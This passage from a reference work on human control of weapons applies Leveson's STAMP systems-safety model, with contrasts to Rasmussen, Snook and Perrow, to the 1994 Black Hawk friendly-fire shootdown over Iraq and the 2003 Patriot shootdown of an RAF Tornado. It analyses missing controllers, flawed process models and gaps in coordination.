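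STAMP is defined so broadly that it can accommodate almost any accident, since one can nearly always name a constraint that somebody failed to enforce. The claim that accidents come from inadequate control is therefore closer to a definition than a discovery. Leveson's stated hypothesis was that systems theory is a useful way to analyse accidents, which people can test by trying it.

### Flaws in the loop

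Leveson classified the flaws that can make control inadequate. In her 2004 version they come under three headings:

- Inadequate enforcement. Nobody identified the hazard, or the controller's procedure, process model or coordination with other controllers was faulty.
- Inadequate execution. The controller gave the right command, but it did not arrive or the equipment did not carry it out.
- Inadequate feedback. The designers provided none, or it was late, inaccurate or lost on the way.

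These apply at every level. A minister's order may never reach the squadrons, just as a pilot's input doesn't reach the rudder if the cable has snapped.

A controller's procedure can also become faulty even if no one changes it. Leveson borrows the psychologist Jacques Leplat's idea of asynchronous evolution, in which one part of a system changes and the others do not. The Ariane 5, for example, flew a different path from the Ariane 4 but kept the older rocket's guidance software.

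Coordination is especially important in armed forces because they divide control among so many units. Leplat suggested that accidents are most likely where two controllers' areas meet or overlap. At one steelworks, a signal that showed transport workers the state of the blast furnace broke down, and the furnace and transport departments each waited for the other to repair it. Controllers whose areas overlap may also issue conflicting orders. In 2002, two aircraft approached each other over southern Germany, and the automatic collision-avoidance system and the air traffic controller gave contradictory instructions. One crew followed the system and the other followed the controller, and the aircraft collided. They would have missed each other if both crews had obeyed the same source.

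A steel industry study cited by Leplat found that 67 percent of technical incidents with material damage occurred in areas that departments shared, although such areas were a small part of the whole. This suggests that sharing an area contributes to incidents, but shared areas may also be where the most dangerous work takes place.

### Six ways a controller can be missing

Leveson's classification covers everything that can go wrong in a control loop, including a snapped cable. Judging whether people control a weapon requires a narrower list of the ways a controller can be missing. A controller is missing when nobody has the duty, the means and the information together to enforce a constraint. The term "missing controller" and the typology below are this reference's own, although most of the material comes from Leveson. The examples are hypothetical.

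| Type of missing controller | Weapons example |
|---|---|
| Duty never assigned | No unit has the job of retesting target recognition after a software update. |
| Duty without means | A commander must keep attacks away from a clinic, but the weapon has no setting for excluded areas. |
| Means without feedback | A crew can abort a loitering weapon at any time but cannot see what it is about to attack. |
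| Wrong process model | A crew believes the weapon stops attacking if it loses radio contact, but the programmers had it continue. |
| Each controller relying on the other | Planners expect the crew to check for civilians, and the crew assumes the planners have done so. |
| Controller too slow for the process | A supervisor needs ten seconds to judge a target, and the weapon fires after four. |

These types can occur together. A crew without feedback will probably soon have a wrong process model as well. The types are still worth distinguishing, because a wrong model can persist despite good feedback if nobody has taught the crew what the display means. When two controllers rely on each other, both may have the means and the information, but each believes the duty lies with the other, so in practice neither has it.

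The types also need different remedies. An order can assign a duty, but it cannot supply a missing setting or shorten a supervisor's reaction time. Telling the supervisor in the last row to be more vigilant would not help. Either the weapon has to wait longer, or someone has to decide earlier by restricting where and against what it can be used.

The main problem in the Australian F-111 program was a lack of feedback, since the wing commander suspended the work once he heard about the symptoms. The case of the painkiller Vioxx in the United States shows that assigning duties is not enough. Matthieu Couturier, a student of Leveson's, examined how the drug stayed on the market until 2004 although trials had linked it to heart attacks. He compared every safety requirement with the responsibilities of each party and found no obvious gaps. On paper, the Food and Drug Administration, the manufacturer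 and physicians were all controllers, responsible for watching for harmful effects. But physicians needed information that did not come from the manufacturer's representatives, and the manufacturer was earning 2.5 billion dollars a year from the drug.

The manufacturer's position shows a limit of the typology. A controller may have the duty, the means and the information to act and still not do so because acting is expensive. Rasmussen's requirement of commitment covers this case, but the typology leaves it out because such a controller is present and can be asked to explain itself, whereas there may be nobody to ask when a controller is missing.

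### When software is the controller

A targeting algorithm meets all four of Leveson's conditions for controlling a process. Its process model is its criteria for a target and its current classification of each object. If that model is wrong, the weapon may attack the wrong thing even if nothing malfunctions.

In a conventional program, an engineer can look up the rule that labelled an aircraft as a missile. If developers trained the software on examples, what it learned may be spread across millions of numerical values, and even they may be unable to say which features of an object produced a label. The crew usually has even less information, perhaps only the label and a percentage. They have to use their own process model, built from training and experience, to supervise the software's process model, which they cannot inspect. In 2004, when software that learns from examples was much less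 common, Leveson cited surveys and studies in which many operators of high-tech systems did not understand how their automation worked.

Better displays help only partly. Leveson draws on Richard Cook's comparison of modern displays with the gauges in an old locomotive, where the flicker of a needle showed the driver both that the engine valves were moving and that the gauge was still connected. Designers of electronic displays have to decide in advance what the operator will need to know. If they do not foresee a situation, they probably will not provide the information needed to handle it. Designers who never considered that a column of ambulances might resemble a military convoy would have had no reason to include a warning about it.

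Having software recommend targets while a person gives the order does not by itself remove the problem. Leveson considers such software critical to safety because it still controls the process indirectly, since the person decides based on what it displays. Its process model therefore matters as much as before. A person with other sources of information can correct it, but someone who sees only the recommendation can do little except agree or refuse.

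A high test score cannot show that a weapon's software is safe. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply Leveson's ideas to artificial intelligence and argue that accuracy, robustness and benchmark performance are properties of a component. They consider tests of these properties necessary but insufficient, even for a large model that seems to do everything itself. In their view, treating such a model as one component combines many parts, inputs and human choices without eliminating the interactions between them. For example, measuring how often a weapon recognizes a tank does not show whether the planners and the crew each expect the other to look for civilians.

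### What Leveson took from Rasmussen

STAMP builds on Rasmussen's work. Leveson kept his levels, the exchange of instructions and reports between them, and his account of how organizations drift towards danger under pressure to be efficient. She argued that Rasmussen and Svedung applied the idea of control only to the upper levels. They still described events as chains of causes and effects, and concentrated on what follows the release of a hazard, as is common in the process industries, where Rasmussen had done most of his work.

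Leveson extended the control loops down into the equipment and added a hierarchy for development, which Rasmussen had treated as an input. Both changes help where autonomous weapons fit Rasmussen's hierarchy poorly. In Leveson's model, the manufacturer and the testers belong to the development hierarchy, and the software is another controller.

An AcciMap analysis starts from what happened and works upwards through the causes, whereas Leveson's starts from the constraints that each party should have enforced, which makes it easier to notice a check that nobody made. Researchers have applied both frameworks to the water contamination in Walkerton, Ontario. Leveson reports that hers took no more resources than the AcciMap, but she was comparing her own method with a rival and gives no figures.

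Rasmussen's model is still better than STAMP at explaining why people behave as they do. *Engineering a Safer World* acknowledges that pressures and values shape human decisions, but says it would be premature to classify them. STAMP can show that a crew stopped checking targets against a second source, but an analyst still needs something like Rasmussen's boundaries to explain why the crew found that reasonable.

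### Do added controls cause new accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that adding a controller where one is missing, such as another alarm, a second reviewer or a backup computer, can make matters worse. He developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Some systems are interactively complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways nobody planned or can readily understand. Some are also tightly coupled, so that one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Perrow held that accidents are inevitable in systems with both properties, and that safety devices add to the complexity.

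*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) recounts the accident at Three Mile Island. Moisture from a leaking seal shut down two cooling pumps. The emergency cooling did not work because someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the valve's indicator light. An automatic safety valve then opened to relieve the pressure and stuck open, and its indicator light failed too. All of this took thirteen seconds. The operators, in a control room with some 2,000 alarms, needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the open one, which had been letting cooling water escape.

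Scharre applies the theory to autonomous weapons, arguing that effective control requires an operator to predict what the weapon will do and to correct it when it does something else. Complexity makes prediction harder, and tight coupling leaves less time for correction. In the worst case, a weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment, but a fleet of weapons with identical software could. Autonomous weapons might therefore cause a far larger disaster than people would, even if they failed less often.

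Leveson and colleagues concede to Perrow that more complex systems are likely to have more accidents, and that redundancy gives little protection against design errors and can encourage people to take risks. In 1986, officials approved launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather partly because each joint had a second rubber seal in case the first one failed. Both seals failed in the cold, and the shuttle was lost.

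Leveson and colleagues deny that accidents are inevitable in whole industries. Perrow classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, but nobody had accidentally detonated a nuclear weapon in more than sixty years, and airliners rarely crash. Mining, which he placed among the more loosely coupled industries, has always been dangerous. They argue that engineers can largely choose how complex and how tightly coupled to make a system. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Many safety measures also make a system simpler, such as replacing a hazardous material with a harmless one or shaping plugs so that nobody can connect the wrong wires.

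Leveson and colleagues make the stronger general argument. Anything with some chance of failing, including a rifle, will eventually have an accident, so predicting one does not tell a government whether to buy a weapon. But their evidence from nuclear weapons is weaker than it looks. They mention Scott Sagan's collection of near misses, which a reader could take as proof of either robust safeguards or luck.

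Their reply also assumes that designers are free to loosen the coupling, and they admit that loosely coupled systems are often less efficient. Militaries often buy autonomous weapons for their faster reactions. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing, and Leveson and colleagues point out that this works because calling it off is nearly always safe. They add that researchers studied the carriers in peacetime, when crews could delay flights in bad weather. A crew facing incoming missiles has no such safe option, since holding fire may also get people killed.

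Whether Perrow's objection applies to a weapon therefore depends on the proposed control. The objection is strong against a second algorithm that checks the first, or more alarms for a crew that already has too many, but weak against measures that restrict what the weapon can do, such as a short flight time, a small supply of ammunition or an operating area with no people in it. These restrictions limit the damage even if nobody understands what has gone wrong. They also reduce the weapon's military value, so commanders will be under pressure to relax them. Restricting each weapon is also not enough to limit the damage a fleet can do. A hundred weapons with two missiles each and the same flaw could still make two hundred wrong attacks, unless someone also restricts how many are active at once.

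## The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown analysed level by level

Two American fighters destroyed two American helicopters over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994. Human pilots found the targets, flew past to look at them and fired the missiles, and no autonomous weapon took part. The case is useful for studying autonomous weapons because its analysis was an early full application of STAMP to a mistaken use of force, and because trained people held every post in the control structure. The attack easily satisfied one of Article 36's elements of meaningful human control, a positive act by a human operator. But the pilots lacked adequate information about the target, and most of the reasons for that originated outside the cockpit.

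*The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, uses the shootdown to evaluate the new model, and *Engineering a Safer World* contains a longer version of the analysis. Both rely on the official investigation, a congressional audit and two books, one by the organizational researcher Scott Snook and one by Joan Piper, the mother of a victim.

### The shootdown

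After the 1991 Gulf War, a multinational force protected Kurdish refugees in northern Iraq and kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone north of the 36th parallel. Fighters patrolled the zone, and US Army helicopters flew below them carrying people and supplies. The crew of an AWACS, a modified Boeing 707 with a radar dome on top, acted as an airborne control tower for both.

That morning two Black Hawk helicopters entered the zone, reported to the AWACS and landed at Zakhu, a town just inside the Iraqi border, to pick up more passengers. They then left for Irbil, much deeper in the zone, with 26 people aboard. About an hour after the helicopters entered, two Air Force F-15s arrived to check the zone for hostile aircraft before anyone else flew in.

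The lead F-15 pilot detected a low, slow-moving contact on his radar. He queried it electronically and got no friendly reply. He reported the contact to the AWACS twice. The first time, a controller answered that he had nothing at that position. The second time, the controller had a radar return there too, but did not suggest that it might be friendly. In clear weather, the pilot flew past at more than 500 miles an hour, compared what he saw with silhouettes in a guide, and mistook the helicopters for Hinds, a Russian type that Iraq flew. He fired at one and his wingman fired at the other. Everyone aboard both helicopters died, about seven minutes after the first radar contact.

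### The equipment

The analysis starts at the bottom of the control structure, where the constraint was that nobody may fire at a friendly aircraft. Nearly all the equipment worked as intended, as at the chemical reactor in England, but the pieces did not work together.

The F-15s had radios that resisted jamming by changing frequency many times a second. One of the Black Hawks had an outdated version of this radio. The other had the current version, but the air headquarters refused to supply the codes needed to synchronize it because not all the Army's helicopters had the current version. The fighter pilots could have switched to an ordinary mode, but their standing orders required this only for certain types of aircraft, which did not include the Black Hawk. The helicopters were also on a different frequency, and mountains blocked many of their signals.

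The electronic query depended on a device in each friendly aircraft that replies automatically with a code. The accident board concluded that the F-15s got no reply to one type of query because the helicopters were using the code for flights outside the zone. An Air Force task force disagreed, concluding that the F-15s should have received a reply whatever the code, given the settings the pilots had described, and that the AWACS was receiving friendly replies at the time. A second, more secure type of query produced a friendly symbol for about one second and then nothing. Investigators took the equipment apart and re-enacted the encounter with the same fighters, but never found out why.

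A system of this kind can confirm that an aircraft is friendly but not that it is hostile, because silence may mean an enemy, a friend behind a mountain or a fault in the equipment. The commander who ran the fighter squadrons' weekly meetings testified that he had repeatedly warned pilots about this and told them that an unknown helicopter was probably American, Turkish or from the United Nations. He advised them that "it is better to miss a shot than be wrong." A developer who programmed an autonomous weapon to treat silence as evidence of hostility would be ignoring this advice in every copy of the weapon.

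### The pilots

The fighter pilots had to know who was in the zone and follow the rules of engagement, which set out the steps to take before firing. Commanders had made these rules cautious to slow down any confrontation and prevent the friendly fire that had been common in the Gulf War.

The visual check was inadequate. The lead pilot recalled three interrupted glances of less than 1.25 seconds each, while he was trying to avoid the mountains, make a radio call and get out his guide. Other pilots who repeated the pass for the accident board could not identify the Black Hawks or see any of the six American flags painted on each one.

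The lead pilot asked his wingman to confirm the identification. The wingman replied "tally two", which the lead pilot took as agreement. The wingman later testified that he had meant only that he could see two helicopters, and that he had said it after the lead pilot announced the attack. Hearings reached different conclusions about the order of the calls, and neither pilot had switched on the tape that would have recorded the view through his display. Fighter pilots try to say as little as possible on the radio, which may have discouraged either of them from asking what the other meant.

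The pilots' process model was wrong in two respects. They did not know what a Black Hawk looked like from above. Helicopters had appeared on only five percent of the slides in their last recognition training, the Army had photographed its helicopters from the ground, and none of the pictures showed the extra fuel tanks that made these two resemble Hinds. The pilots also believed that no friendly aircraft could be in the zone, because standing orders forbade anyone to enter before the fighters had checked it. The task force had made an exception for Army helicopters but had not told the fighter pilots. The lead pilot asked for updates after starting his engines and again just before entering the zone, and both times heard that there was nothing new. He did not reconsider when he found a helicopter there, possibly because the pilots believed what they had been told. *Engineering a Safer World*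 offers this as a simpler possibility than the elaborate psychological theories about his failure to reconsider.

That does not explain why the F-15 pilots attacked so quickly. The rules required them to report an unidentified aircraft to a senior officer aboard the AWACS before attacking, and the lead pilot did not. The helicopters had flown less than 14 miles since he first detected them and were no threat to a fighter. According to the mission director on the ground, the F-15s could have returned to Turkey, refuelled and still caught the helicopters.

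One explanation is that briefings had simplified the rules of engagement, so some pilots did not know everything they had to consider, such as whether an aircraft was lost, in distress or carrying defectors. But a week earlier, after F-15 pilots had at first ignored an order to break off an interception, their superiors had reminded them to report to the officer on the AWACS. Another explanation is rivalry. F-16s were due in the zone ten to fifteen minutes later, and any delay might have given their pilots the chance to shoot down the supposed enemy. *Engineering a Safer World* does not choose between the explanations, because the pilots' accounts changed over time and they faced possible prison sentences.

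The choice matters for deciding whether a controller was missing. The pilots clearly had a wrong process model of who was in the zone, which is one of the six types. The lead pilot had a working radio and knew he had found an aircraft he could not identify electronically. If he also knew the rule that he had to report it, a controller was present and did not use the control he had.

### The AWACS crew

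The AWACS mission crew had to track every aircraft in the zone and warn fighters if they were targeting a friendly one. About nineteen people divided this work. A surveillance section detected and identified unknown aircraft, and a weapons section, under a senior director, was responsible for friendly ones. In the weapons section, an en-route controller handled aircraft flying to and from the zone, and a zone controller handled those inside it. An aircraft crossing the border was supposed to pass from one controller to the other.

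The en-route controller never handed the helicopters over to the zone controller, who was talking to the F-15s and did not know the helicopters were there. When the helicopters flew behind mountains, the letter H that marked them disappeared from the senior director's screen. To alert the senior director, the surveillance officer placed an arrow at their last known position, and a light began to blink on the director's console. The director did not respond, and after sixty seconds the computer removed the arrow and turned off the light. A minute after the fighters entered the zone, the en-route controller deleted the last symbol for the helicopters.

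At his trial, the senior director said the crew had deleted the helicopter symbol because commanders on the ground were watching the same picture, and the crew did not want to show them a helicopter at a position it might have left. The crew apparently had no way to show that a friendly helicopter was somewhere in the area but that its position was unknown. In effect, they had to choose between an inaccurate symbol and none, and deleting it left anyone watching the screen with no sign that a helicopter was there.

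Most of these decisions followed established practice. Helicopters usually flew only as far as Zakhu, so transferring them to another controller for a few minutes seemed a waste of effort. The mission crew commander testified that nobody had the specific job of monitoring helicopters in the zone, which is the clearest example in the accident of a duty never assigned. A colleague recalled the advice the crew received on arrival about helicopters: "They're there, but don't pay any attention to them."

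The surveillance officer and the controllers were also relying on each other. She testified that her section was responsible for aircraft south of the 36th parallel, while the controllers thought her section tracked unknown aircraft everywhere. Air Force regulations supported the controllers' view. Leveson and colleagues caution that fear of prosecution may have shaped this testimony as well.

The en-route controller also had a wrong process model. The helicopter pilots had reported that they were flying from "Whiskey" to "Lima", code names for Zakhu and Irbil. He did not know which town Lima was and did not look it up, so he assumed they were still near the border. The pilots thought the AWACS was following their route. Defence lawyers at the trial later found no crew member at the AWACS home base who had used the code names.

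Training had not prepared the crew for any of this. It was their first day working together. They had completed one of the two required simulator sessions, but some members were absent, the maps were out of date and the list of friendly aircraft did not include Black Hawks. The zone controller had qualified two months earlier and had never done the job before. Guidance at the time suggested giving that position to the least experienced controller.

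The task force had foreseen that crews trained in Oklahoma might not know local practice, so two instructors flew with every new crew on its first mission. During the encounter one was taking a break in the galley and the other was asleep. They might not have prevented the accident even if they had been at their posts, because they had much the same process model as the crew they were assigned to correct. The instructor who was asleep testified that he had seen helicopters fly beyond Zakhu before and had not thought it necessary to teach crews the code names.

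### The officer who could have stopped it

The pilots should have reported to the airborne command element, or ACE, the officer who represented the air commander aboard the AWACS. He had to make sure that pilots followed the rules of engagement, and he reported to the mission director on the ground. He had flown 125 combat missions and had the authority to call off the attack. A colleague had used that authority in the incident a week earlier.

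He had a radar screen, but testified that he could not read its symbols: "I have no idea what those little blips mean." He depended on the crew to tell him about unidentified aircraft, and they did not. He therefore had the means of control but lacked feedback. He overheard the lead pilot report a contact, but expected the pilots to ask him for guidance before doing anything irreversible, as they normally did. When they announced that they were "engaged", he thought they were going down for a closer look. The mission director relied on the picture sent down from the AWACS, which no longer included the helicopters.

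The pilots had already fired their missiles by the time the ACE might have understood what was happening. Leveson and colleagues point out that the delay in this control loop was unusual because it lay in the controller rather than in, for example, a slow sensor. The ACE was too slow to control the engagement, but the pilots could have taken much longer over it, because the two helicopters were flying slowly away from the fighters.

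The rules gave the ACE a veto, but it worked only if the pilots asked for permission and waited for an answer. Nothing in the aircraft prevented them from firing without one. Trabucco's hypothetical drone operator was in a similar position to the ACE, with the authority to refuse permission for a weapon that could be fired without it.

### The task force command

The three levels below failed in different ways, but many of their problems came from the way command was divided above them. The Army's own headquarters had "operational control" of the helicopters, meaning that it could assign their tasks. The air headquarters had operational control of Air Force aircraft but only "tactical control" of the helicopters, a narrower power to direct their movements inside the zone. The two chains of command met only at the commander of the whole task force.

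This arrangement can work if somebody keeps both sides informed. In September 1991 the mission changed and much of the ground force went home. The officer who had coordinated the two headquarters also left, and nobody took over his duties. The task force never completed a revised operations plan. By early 1994 the Army helicopter unit had stopped sending anyone to the weekly scheduling meeting.

The Black Hawk flight carried senior officers from several countries and needed the personal approval of the task force commander. The Army requested permission on 12 April and got it on 13 April. A communications office at the air base knew both destinations that evening. The information had gone up one chain of command, but there was no procedure for passing it down the other, so it never reached the staff who prepared the daily flying orders, the mission director or the ACE.

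Unlike the F-15 squadron, an F-16 squadron across the street had the helicopters' schedule, because its pilots sometimes flew low and its officers made a point of collecting the details. The task force commander flew with the F-16 squadron and saw the helicopter times in its briefings. He also rode in the Black Hawks, heard their pilots report positions to the AWACS, and concluded that its crew was tracking them. Checking in person was good practice, but he happened to see the parts of the system that worked. His process model was wrong because he had no regular feedback from the rest.

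The analysis of the higher levels also changes the assessment of the helicopter pilots. At the level of the equipment, they seem to have made two mistakes by using the wrong identification code and the wrong frequency. But for at least two years, Air Force units had received a printed version of the daily flying orders that included a new code for the zone, while the Army had received an electronic version without it. The task force commander testified that the helicopters deliberately stayed on the en-route frequency as a safety measure, because they lacked the jam-resistant radios. Nobody had coordinated this measure with the orders given to the fighters, so it provided no protection. Of all the published accounts, only Piper's had included this testimony, which she heard at the public hearings.

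Some people had tried to fix the problems. Helicopter pilots testified that six months before the shootdown they had complained about fighters locking their radars onto them, and had argued that they urgently needed to be able to talk to the fighter pilots. They did not get new radios until after the accident. Commanders had called a safety meeting the week before the shootdown because there had been so many close calls involving undisciplined flying. The task force commander said he had asked several times for an experienced F-15 pilot on his staff and that a superior had told him none could be spared. The helicopter pilots and the commander both lacked the means to carry out their duties, and in both cases somebody above them had turned down or ignored the request.

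### Practical drift

Snook's book *Friendly Fire* (2000) explains the same accident through what he calls practical drift, which his publisher describes as the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". He found that the people involved had behaved much as one would expect. His idea is close to Rasmussen's account of drift towards the safety boundary, but Snook measures drift away from written procedure.

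Practical drift describes the AWACS crews' behaviour well. They found an easier way to handle helicopters, it worked for nearly three years, and then one flight went further than usual. Leveson explains this part of the accident the same way. She and Snook disagree about how much else drift explains and about several specific causes.

Snook attributes the failure of the en-route and zone controllers to communicate partly to a faulty radar console, which forced the en-route controller to move from his usual seat beside the zone controller. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson objects that crews did not transfer helicopters even when the two controllers sat side by side, and that this en-route controller could not have told his colleague where the helicopters were because he did not know. Snook also emphasizes that the crew had never trained as a team. The 2002 paper included this as one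 possible explanation, but in the book Leveson finds it unconvincing because experienced controllers and even the instructors were just as confused about helicopters. She blames the managers who had never made anyone responsible for them.

Leveson's position is stronger in both arguments. A different seating plan or more time together might have prevented this accident by luck, but would have left the duty unassigned. Her account also covers the problems that drift cannot explain. The helicopter pilots were following their written orders, and the orders were wrong. Enforcing written procedures alone would have required the fighter pilots to report to the ACE, which might well have saved the helicopters, but the Black Hawks would still have used the wrong code and a radio frequency the fighters could not hear.

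Snook's account better explains how a gap can stay hidden. STAMP identifies a duty that nobody had, but this gap was much the same on the first day of the operation as on the last. Explaining why nobody noticed it requires describing how crews learned to manage without that duty and how each uneventful flight confirmed that they could. Leveson's own analysis relies on this kind of explanation when it describes local adaptations that masked the problems for years.

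### Over 130 mistakes and one trial

An Air Force official familiar with the investigations said they had identified over 130 mistakes. Accident boards, lawyers, reporters and congressional staff worked for two years without tracing the shootdown to any one cause. The Secretary of Defense summarized the accident board's report in four points: the pilots misidentified the helicopters, the AWACS crew did not intervene, nobody had integrated the helicopters into the operation, and the identification systems failed. *Engineering a Safer World* argues that a list this short prevents people from learning from the accident.

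The STAMP analysis differs less from the official account than this suggests. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors, found that the accident board's report had focused on problems of command and control, and much of the STAMP analysis comes from the board's report. The model's main contribution was to organise the investigators' findings by who should have enforced which constraint at each level. It also gave analysts a reason to ask why the helicopters were on the wrong frequency, but they knew the answer only because Piper had attended the hearings. The analysis does not rank its findings, so it would not help a commander with the money to correct only five of the 130 mistakes decide which five to choose.

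A hearing in the autumn of 1994 considered whether to charge the wingman with 26 counts of negligent homicide, but only the AWACS senior director faced a court-martial, which acquitted him. Another officer received a letter of reprimand and nine others received administrative letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling, according to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1998).

The corrective measures after the accident were broader than the punishments. The Black Hawks got compatible radios and white stripes on their rotor blades. Their pilots had to use the zone's code and frequency, and AWACS crews had to broadcast the positions of friendly helicopters to everyone in the zone. An F-15 pilot joined the task force staff. But at the level of the ACE and the mission director, the only change was to clarify their roles. Commanders also revised the rules of engagement but kept the revisions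 secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new rules made pilots wait for the ACE's answer.

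## The 2003 Patriot shootdown of a British Tornado

In 2003, the crew of an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that they had seen only as a symbol on a screen. The F-15 pilots who shot down the helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994 had flown past and looked at them first. Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system that tracks objects by radar and launches missiles at them. Its software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters such as the battery's own.

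The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the official British inquiry. Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, early in the war, the Tornado was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base. The Patriot battery's crew, who were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They queried the object electronically but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence. The Tornado's crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died instantly.

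That night, Patriot's software picked out the target and labelled it, and a person then decided to fire. But the crew had almost no other information with which to check the label.

### The nine steps of CAST

McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, examined the accident with CAST, the procedure for applying STAMP to an accident that has already happened. The study is a master's thesis that Leveson supervised at MIT. CAST has nine steps:

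1. Identify the system and the hazards involved.
2. Identify the safety constraints and requirements that go with those hazards.
3. Document the control structure, including each controller's responsibilities, means of control and feedback.
4. Establish the events that led directly to the loss.
5. Analyse the loss at the physical level and ask why the controls there did not prevent it.
6. Move up the control structure and ask how each level allowed the inadequate control below it.
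7. Examine communication and coordination across the whole structure.
8. Look for changes over time that moved the system towards higher risk.
9. Write recommendations.

The sixth step takes the most work. For each constraint, the analyst determines whether nobody was responsible for enforcing it, or whether somebody was but did not enforce it adequately. For each important decision, the analyst also reconstructs what the person knew and didn't know, the circumstances, and any flaws in the person's process model.

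McCarthy defined the system as the arrangements for preventing friendly fire between ground-based missile units and aircraft in the same theatre of war. He named three hazards: a friendly aircraft is within range of a missile battery, nobody identifies it correctly, and the battery engages it. He conceded that nobody could remove the first hazard without giving up the mission. He derived four constraints from these hazards. Friendly aircraft must be identifiable as friendly, nobody may launch missiles at them, there must be a way to end an engagement after a mistaken launch, and air and ground forces must coordinate.

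His control structure has a combined headquarters in Qatar at the top, with an air command and a land command below it. The RAF wing and the Tornado are under the air command, and the Patriot battalion and its battery are under the land command.

### How a Tornado met the criteria for a missile

Patriot's software classified objects by their flight profile and other characteristics, including failure to reply to an identification query. As in the Black Hawk case, a friendly aircraft could also fail to reply, for example because its transponder, the device that answers such queries, was broken. Patriot's designers had still made a missing reply count towards a hostile classification in every battery.

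The flight profile should have provided a further check, but the criteria were very broad because the designers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. McCarthy writes that the Tornado was making a combat landing, in which the pilot stays high until close to the airfield and then dives towards the runway. Its profile met the criteria as it began to descend.

The coalition had two kinds of identification code in Iraq, an encrypted one called Mode 4 and an unencrypted one called Mode 1, which all its aircraft used. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked throughout, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The Tornado's ground crew had tested Mode 4 before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches at the appropriate times. But the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. It concluded that the transponder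 had a fault, most likely a power failure that might not have shown up in the cockpit. The crew could follow the procedures for flying home without a working transponder only if they knew about the fault.

The inquiry counted the lack of Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, and McCarthy regards the codes as a double-check on Mode 4. This may overstate their value, because if a power failure shut down the whole transponder, the Tornado would not have replied in Mode 1 either.

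An RAF missile unit provided a more independent check by regularly querying departing aircraft, but it neither reported the Tornado nor logged a fault. McCarthy suggests that the unit's own equipment may have failed, or that the unit may not have queried the Tornado or may not have noticed the lack of a reply. If a check produces a report only when it finds a fault, the absence of a report does not show that anyone carried out the check.

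The US Army had trained the Patriot crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training had focused on generic threats, not on those in Iraq or on recognizing false alarms. According to the inquiry, if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew had one minute to stop what might have been a real missile, and any delay would have used up part of it.

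### Narrowing the criteria to local threats

The inquiry thought the criteria should have been "much tauter", based on the known threat from Iraq. The corresponding constraint is that someone must narrow a battery's criteria to the missiles the enemy actually has. McCarthy's findings on this constraint are listed below by level.

| Level | Finding on the criteria |
|---|---|
| Combined headquarters | Its policies were not restrictive enough to prevent misclassification |
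| Air command | None |
| Land command | None |
| Patriot battalion | It did not instruct the battery to narrow the criteria |
| Patriot battery | It used the programmed criteria unchanged |
| RAF wing and Tornado | None, since they had no control over Patriot |

The battery's crew could have entered narrower criteria by hand, using a series of tabular displays, but someone would have had to tell them what to enter. The battalion headquarters normally sent such settings over a data link that this battery did not have. McCarthy points out that the battalion could have passed them by voice, through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The relay was too slow for checking a suspicious object within a minute, but the battalion could have used it to send settings well before any attack.

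The battery therefore had the means to narrow the criteria, and the battalion apparently had the information or could have got it. McCarthy does not establish whether anyone had the duty to do so. Of the six ways a controller can be missing, the best fit is probably that nobody was ever assigned the duty, but each level may have expected another to do the job. CAST's sixth step is supposed to settle this. McCarthy may have missed the question because he did not list the constraint in the second step. It first appears as a fault in his analysis of the equipment.

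His recommendations have the same weakness. He recommends changing the battery's procedures so that the criteria are narrow enough, having the battalion ensure that they are, and investigating the policies at the top. This makes three parties responsible for one job, so each can again rely on the others. It would be safer to name one unit to set the criteria and another to confirm that every battery has loaded them.

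Whoever sets the criteria also has to accept a risk. McCarthy warns that the criteria must be neither too broad nor too narrow. If they omit a missile that the enemy turns out to have, the battery's own crew may die. If they are too broad, the battery may shoot down a friendly aircraft and kill its crew. A battery crew is poorly placed to weigh these errors because only the first threatens its own members. This is a reason to give the decision to a level of command responsible for both the batteries and the aircraft, which in McCarthy's structure was the combined headquarters.

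The table omits Patriot's developer because McCarthy's control structure covers only operations. The structure leaves out Leveson's development hierarchy, where the worldwide criteria must have originated, so McCarthy does not examine whether the developer told armies to narrow those criteria before use.

### Running the battery without its link

The battery had no data link because its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. The British summary describes the crew as "operating autonomously", which here means that the battery was working without its headquarters. The phrase does not refer to how much the software decides.

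McCarthy calls this arrangement a "conscious decision" made when the shipment was late. He cites no source, but the battery could hardly have begun operating without its main communications equipment unless someone had allowed it. The battery was there to protect the ground troops at Camp Doha from missile attack, and keeping it switched off would have left them less protected.

The decision to switch it on may well have been right, but nothing in the public record suggests that anyone adjusted what depended on the link. Without the link, the crew could not receive outside information about aircraft identity and had to get codes and settings some other way. The rules of engagement still allowed them to fire in self-defence. McCarthy found it unclear whether the battalion had considered the danger to friendly aircraft, and he recommends specific conditions for operating without a link, such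 as having all identification modes working.

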